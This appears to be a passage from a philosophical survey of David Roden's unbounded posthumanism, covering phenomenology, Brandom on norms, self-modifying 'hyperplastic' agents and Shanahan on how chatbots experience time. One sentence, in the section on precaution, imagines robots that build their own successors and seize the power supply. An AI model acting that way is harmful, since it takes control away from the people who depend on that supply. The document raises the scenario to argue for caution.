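The reply is fair, but Roden's wording invited the objection. In the abstract of the 2013 paper, he recommends keeping the discipline "as a descriptive, empirical method", which sounds like a way of gathering data. Once he has clarified this, he and Thompson disagree about less than the review implies. Both want phenomenologists and scientists to learn from each other. They still differ over whether any of the phenomenologists' results have transcendental authority. The usefulness of Ratcliffe's work to psychiatry does not settle that,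 because a concept can help describe human illness without applying to every possible mind.

### Wheeler's distinction

In *Science Friction*, another paper in the same volume, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2013) tries to keep a place for transcendental claims within a scientific view of the mind. He uses the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between *constitutive* accounts, which explain what makes something an agent or a thinker, and *enabling* accounts, which describe the causal processes that allow such a thing to exist and work. Wheeler assigns constitutive accounts to phenomenologists and enabling accounts to cognitive scientists.

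His main example is everyday skilled action, as Husserl's student Martin Heidegger described it. To a person using familiar tools, some things already matter and invite certain actions, without her first perceiving neutral objects and then working out what they are for. Wheeler compares this with robots whose internal states represent their surroundings in terms of how their bodies can interact with them. We might learn from Heidegger's description that an agent must be sensitive to what is relevant in its situation, and the robots illustrate one kind of mechanism that could produce this sensitivity.

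Despite this division of labour, Wheeler allows discoveries about mechanisms to influence transcendental claims, including claims about what agency is. As Carel and Meacham explain, he asks only that philosophy be consistent with science. He calls the result a "domesticated" transcendental. Heidegger held, for example, that a human agent always meets the world through meanings that her culture has already given it. Wheeler accepts that these meanings vary between times and places, and that science can study both their forms and the mechanisms behind them.

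Roden thinks Wheeler has conceded more than he realises. Wheeler accepts that science can revise our view of *which* meanings shape an agent's world, but he seems to consider it more certain that some such meanings always do. Yet he also says that for a naturalist, philosophy is continuous with science. Roden replies that if so, no part of philosophy is immune from revision in principle, and scientific findings could also overturn the claim that some meanings always shape an agent's world. McDowell's distinction between two questions about agents doesn't make the answer to either immune from such revision.

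A follower of Husserl could escape this reply by denying that philosophy and science are continuous. Roden's other reply, which depends on the darkness of time, is meant to apply to her too. Heidegger's claim about culture rests on an account of how human beings exist in time, with a past that has already shaped their situation. If reflection gives us only a limited understanding of experienced time, we don't know which things must have it, and so can't be sure that every agent must have been shaped by a culture.

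Roden supports this with the work of Bernard Stiegler and Martin Hägglund, who draw on Derrida. On their reading, the structure that phenomenologists find in experienced time also occurs throughout living things and technology, far beyond anything we would call a subject. Roden does not claim that they have found the true transcendental conditions. He thinks that being able to extend the description so far shows how little it settles about its subject matter.

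This second reply applies only where a constitutive claim depends on the fine structure of time, and Heidegger's claim about culture may not. A person can know that her upbringing shaped what she notices without knowing whether her experience is continuous at the scale of milliseconds. Roden would need to show why doubt about that continuity is a reason to doubt the influence of her upbringing.

A claim can be open to revision without being doubtful. Physicists could in principle give up the conservation of energy, but they rely on it every day. A phenomenologist who no longer asked for a guarantee could treat retention in a similar way. It is hard to see how any creature could follow a melody without somehow keeping hold of the notes that have just passed, which is a good but not conclusive reason to expect retention in creatures we have never met.

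## The argument about posthuman and machine minds

A phenomenologist can reasonably guess that any alien able to follow a melody has retention, and she could withdraw the guess if she met an alien that followed melodies without it. The philosophers whom Roden calls bounded posthumanists want more than a guess about what every agent must be like.

### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets the view out as an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

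1. Some constraints on thought and action hold for every agent.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints hold for all agents.
3. Human beings know that they are agents.
4. So human beings can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So human beings can correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the constraints too.

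Philosophers differ over what the constraints are. A follower of Husserl would include a continuous awareness of time. Daryl Wennemann, in *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), draws his constraints from Kant. He thinks that a true agent must be a person, someone who can justify her actions by reasons and shared norms and who sees herself as a member of a community. Posthuman agents might then be robots with strange bodies and habits, but they would still have to be social beings, and they would probably use language.

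Roden's own *unbounded posthumanism* leaves the nature of posthuman agents "to be settled empirically (or technologically)". They might be talkative and sociable, or differ from us in ways we can't imagine until somebody makes one. He still needs some idea of an agent, because his disconnection thesis applies only to agents. In *Posthuman Life* he requires only that an agent maintain itself by exploiting its surroundings to survive and becoming useful to other things. Roden calls this capacity "functional autonomy" and treats it as a matter of degree. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a new skill increases it. Something could have a great deal of it without giving reasons or belonging to a community.

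Metzinger thinks that we experience the world as selves, each in one place and one present, because our senses and limbs belong to a single body. He suggests that a swarm of mobile processors might have experiences that belong to no self. We may be unable to imagine this, but Roden thinks our failure may reflect how human minds work rather than a necessary truth about experience.

### From dark experience to other minds

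Roden (2014) argues against bounded posthumanism in "Weird Tales", the fourth chapter of *Posthuman Life*. Four years later, Roden summarised the part of the argument about dark experience in these steps.

1. Phenomenologists hold that the flow of experienced time is a condition of experiencing objects, and so of having a world at all.
2. They claim to know this because they can grasp the structure of that flow in their own experience.
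3. But that structure is dark, if Roden's argument from overreach is sound.
4. So having the experience does not tell us what its structure is, or whether that structure is what gives us a world.
5. Someone who can't discover the structure of her own experience by reflection can't know by reflection that every other mind must share it.
6. So reflection on human experience gives us no warrant for limits on what posthuman minds could be like.

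A phenomenologist might object to the fifth step on the grounds that we can know something is necessary without knowing its nature. People knew that fire needs air long before they knew about oxygen. But they learned this by watching fires go out, not by reflecting on what fire is. If we learn in a similar way that minds need some awareness of time, the discovery will be empirical, and a new kind of mind could overturn it.

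The sixth step is too broad because it moves from the experience of time to human experience in general. A limit based on something else, such as Heidegger's claim about culture, would need a separate answer.

Even where Roden's inference succeeds, it shows only that we can't infer the constraints on all agents from our own case. Such constraints may still exist. The inference also doesn't make strange minds likely, since every posthuman could still experience time and enjoy gossip as we do. Roden sometimes claims more than this. In the abstract of his 2018 article, he writes that unbounded posthumanism "denies there is any theory of agency that could apply to all agents", but our ignorance of such a theory is no evidence that none exists.

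Limits might also come from the sciences. Any agent made of matter needs energy, and no signal inside it can travel faster than light, so a very large mind could not coordinate its parts instantly. Posthumans who descended from us through genetic engineering would inherit much of our biology. Posthumans who talked to one another would need signals they could learn and tell apart. Roden can accept all these limits, because they rest on evidence and are open to revision.

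In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kasper Raus reads Roden more strongly, writing that Roden finds "no a priori or a posteriori limit" to how weird posthuman experience could be. That means no limit we could know without evidence from the world, and none we could learn from such evidence. Roden's own wording supports only the first claim. He says that we can infer nothing a priori about posthumans by reflecting on the conditions of meaning and thought, but he leaves the rest to empirical inquiry, which might well discover limits. Raus may mean only that we have no evidence of a limit yet, since there are no posthumans to study. That would be closer to Roden's view, though what we know of physics already applies to posthumans.

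### Limits from social practice

Wennemann's condition does not concern the fine structure of time, so Roden needs another argument against it. His main target is the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who has a much more detailed theory of the same kind. According to Brandom, having beliefs in the full sense means taking part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which people hold one another to norms.

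Roden asks what makes a piece of behaviour count as following one norm and not another. Among creatures without language, one might open a door to those who hold a ticket. It may be following the rule that ticket-holders can come in. But it could also be following a rule that admits only ticket-holders born within five miles, or misapplying a rule that bars everybody. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many rules.

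Roden thinks the most plausible answer is that the creature follows whichever norm a competent interpreter would find in its behaviour. But this theory assumes an interpreter who can already think, and it doesn't explain what makes anyone an interpreter.

Roden considers such theories unilluminating rather than false. We interpret one another every day, but this doesn't teach us what interpretation is or what kinds of being could do it. He therefore calls our interpretive practices dark too. A defender of Brandom could reply that every explanation has to start somewhere, and that interpreters are a reasonable place to start. But she could not then claim to have shown that every possible agent must belong to a community. Wennemann may be right about posthumans, but we have no good reason to think so in advance. Roden adds that if serious agency required taking part in linguistic or cultural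 practices, almost no nonhuman animal would be an agent.

### The hyperplastic agent

Roden also tries to describe an agent that would break the proposed limits. A *hyperplastic* agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing its agency or its ability to make more changes. Roden got the idea from Steve Omohundro's speculations about the goals of intelligent robots, as he explains in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*. If the taste of milk brought back unpleasant memories, a human might need hours of therapy to break the association, while a hyperplastic agent would find and cut the physical connections responsible.

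The argument assumes a view of how minds relate to bodies that Roden takes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin was murdered. To attribute this belief to her, we have to make sense of her as a whole, including what else she believes and what it would be reasonable for her to conclude. We may revise our view of her beliefs for reasons unrelated to the physical facts about her brain. So nobody could infer Helen's beliefs from those facts, even though the beliefs depend on her brain.

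A hyperplastic agent would plan its changes to itself, because it would want to survive, remain hyperplastic and achieve any other aims it had. Suppose it stated these aims as we might, in terms of beliefs and desires. It might intend, for example, to go on wanting to sail round the world. But every change it makes to itself is physical, and it has no law for predicting which beliefs and desires will result.

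We manage without such laws because rough generalisations are good enough. We expect a person to keep a belief until she finds evidence against it, and this usually works because human brains keep much the same design. A hyperplastic agent could not rely on that expectation, since its next alteration might remove the belief whatever the evidence. Talk of belief and desire would therefore be useless to it, and it would have to plan using states that it could predict from its physical structure.

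It would be equally useless to anyone trying to understand the agent from outside. Davidson thought that we interpret a stranger by assuming that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. A hyperplastic agent would have no stable beliefs for us to start from. Roden concludes that we could not understand such agents without abandoning the framework we use to understand ourselves. In the article on Brandom, he says that they would defeat interpreters who think in language as we do, but might not be beyond all interpretation.

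The milk example fits badly with this argument. To remove the bad memories, the agent has to know which physical connections store them, and that knowledge lets it predict some of the mental effects of changing itself. Roden could reply that the knowledge holds only until the agent redesigns itself more deeply, but then talk of belief and desire would be useful between redesigns.

Even if the agent can change everything about itself, it may also have good reason to redesign itself rarely. If it has long-term aims, it would risk losing them with each redesign. We might interpret it between redesigns as we interpret anyone else. It could test a change on a copy of itself and see how the copy behaved. Davidson's view rules out strict inferences from physical structure to beliefs, but it allows us to learn about beliefs from behaviour.

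If Davidson is wrong and mental states can be inferred from physical ones, a hyperplastic agent could work out what it would believe after each change. Roden accepts that his conclusion depends on Davidson's assumption that they cannot be inferred this way. The argument is therefore most effective against philosophers who share this assumption and also think every agent must be interpretable.

In 2018 Roden described hyperplasticity as an ideal limit and admitted that much of it may be impossible "in worlds like ours". He offered the case as "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that our ideas of agency may not apply far beyond our own circumstances. Treating it as a warning seems right. He says that bounded posthumanism is false if a hyperplastic agent is possible, but he has not shown that one is possible.

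Roden's view of how alien posthumans could be has changed more than once. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, held that they might be unintelligible in human terms. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he in effect argued against this earlier view, claiming that nothing is uninterpretable to humans in principle because no human essence fixes what we could understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways. By 2016, in a passage quoted on the blog Synthetic Zero, he again thought that "there might be radical aliens". His argument about hyperplastic agents doesn't rule out the go-betweens, who would be free to drop the human framework when they needed to.

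### Making posthumans in order to know them

Raus compares Roden's posthumans with the bat in a 1974 paper by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that there is something it is like to be a bat, but that we can't know what it is like from our human point of view. Roden's claim about dark experience adds another difficulty. If Roden is right, even having the bat's point of view might not be enough to understand its experiences. A person who became a bat would have a bat's experiences, but she might understand their structure as little as she now understands the structure of experienced time.

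If scientists can study the dark parts of human experience through their effects, they can try the same with a bat. They can't do this with posthumans, because there are none to study. Roden therefore thinks we can get substantive knowledge of posthumans only by making them or becoming them. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he compares the appearance of posthumans to processes whose results nobody can work out from the starting conditions without letting them run. After posthumans have appeared once, we might be able to predict when it will happen again.

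We would like to know what posthumans are like before we decide whether to create them. People who develop powerful technologies have a duty to consider the possible consequences, so it would be irresponsible to ignore posthumans. But we may be unable to evaluate lives so different from our own. Roden calls this problem the "posthuman impasse". He responds that since we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, and can do so only once they exist, we have an interest in making or becoming them.

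Roden considers the objection that we should take precautions because some posthumans could be disastrous for us. He replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A more moderate rule would require evidence that a particular technology was dangerous, but he thinks we would get this evidence only when posthumans were about to appear. Raus compares the predicament to crossing a bridge and realising it only from the other side.

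Roden is right about the strict rule, but he gives up on the moderate one too quickly. We don't need to know what a posthuman's life is like to know that it could harm us. Robots that built their own successors and took over the power supply would be dangerous whatever they experienced, and engineers might see signs of this danger in much simpler machines. Other interests can also outweigh our interest in finding something out. For example, eating an unfamiliar mushroom would show whether it is poisonous, but avoiding poisoning matters more than finding out.

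In 2018 Roden raised a further problem that making posthumans would not solve. Becoming posthuman might alter the values by which people judge the change. They might approve of a result that their earlier selves would have rejected, and it is unclear whose verdict should count. Roden concludes that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without "pre-empting our deliberation".

### Are there hidden facts about exotic minds?

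Nagel feared there might be facts about a bat's experience that no human concept could capture. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the British computer scientist Murray Shanahan tries to dispel this kind of worry about chatbots. He does not discuss Roden, but his view partly conflicts with Roden's. Shanahan draws on the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that philosophical puzzles arise when we take words too far from their everyday use. We learn to use the word "conscious" by living with other people in a shared world. Shanahan thinks that once we have described how people use such words, no hidden fact remains to worry about.

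Shanahan asks us to imagine something whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society but makes no sense to us at all. He thinks our concept of consciousness does not apply to such a thing, so it is a mistake to say that, for all we know, it might be conscious in some way we can't detect. For exotic beings that we can get to know, he hopes society will reach a consensus about how to speak of them and treat them, informed by science and by experience of living with them.

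Shanahan applies this approach to the experience of time. A chatbot produces text one small piece at a time, and its computers can pause for any length of time between pieces without changing the result. A child catching a ball could not pause her brain in this way. Shanahan resists the inference that a chatbot's experience, if it had any, would consist of isolated instants, without Husserl's retention and protention, because the system processes the conversation so far each time it predicts the next piece. But he also doubts that there must be a fact about how such a system experiences time. We might come to call it conscious and still find that talk of experiencing time doesn't apply to it. He limits the discussion to chatbots like those of early 2024, without tools or memory between conversations, so it doesn't directly cover the AI agents now in use.

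A hyperplastic agent that nobody could interpret would be much like Shanahan's inscrutable being. In 2018 Roden considered a similar objection about agency, that it makes no sense to call something an agent if nobody could recognise it as one. He answered that "agent" would then mean only whatever our own practices lead us to call an agent, which is little help when we are asking about a future without us. He admitted that his answer leaves us without a general test for agency, so we can't use the disconnection thesis to tell when something has become posthuman.

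Shanahan's approach is a weaker objection to what Roden says about human experience. Wittgenstein remarked that if nothing can be said about a thing, we may as well do without it. This counts against the "thick" reading of darkness, which puts it beyond all theory. The "thin" reading leaves plenty to say, because experimenters can measure what a listener can't tell by reflection.
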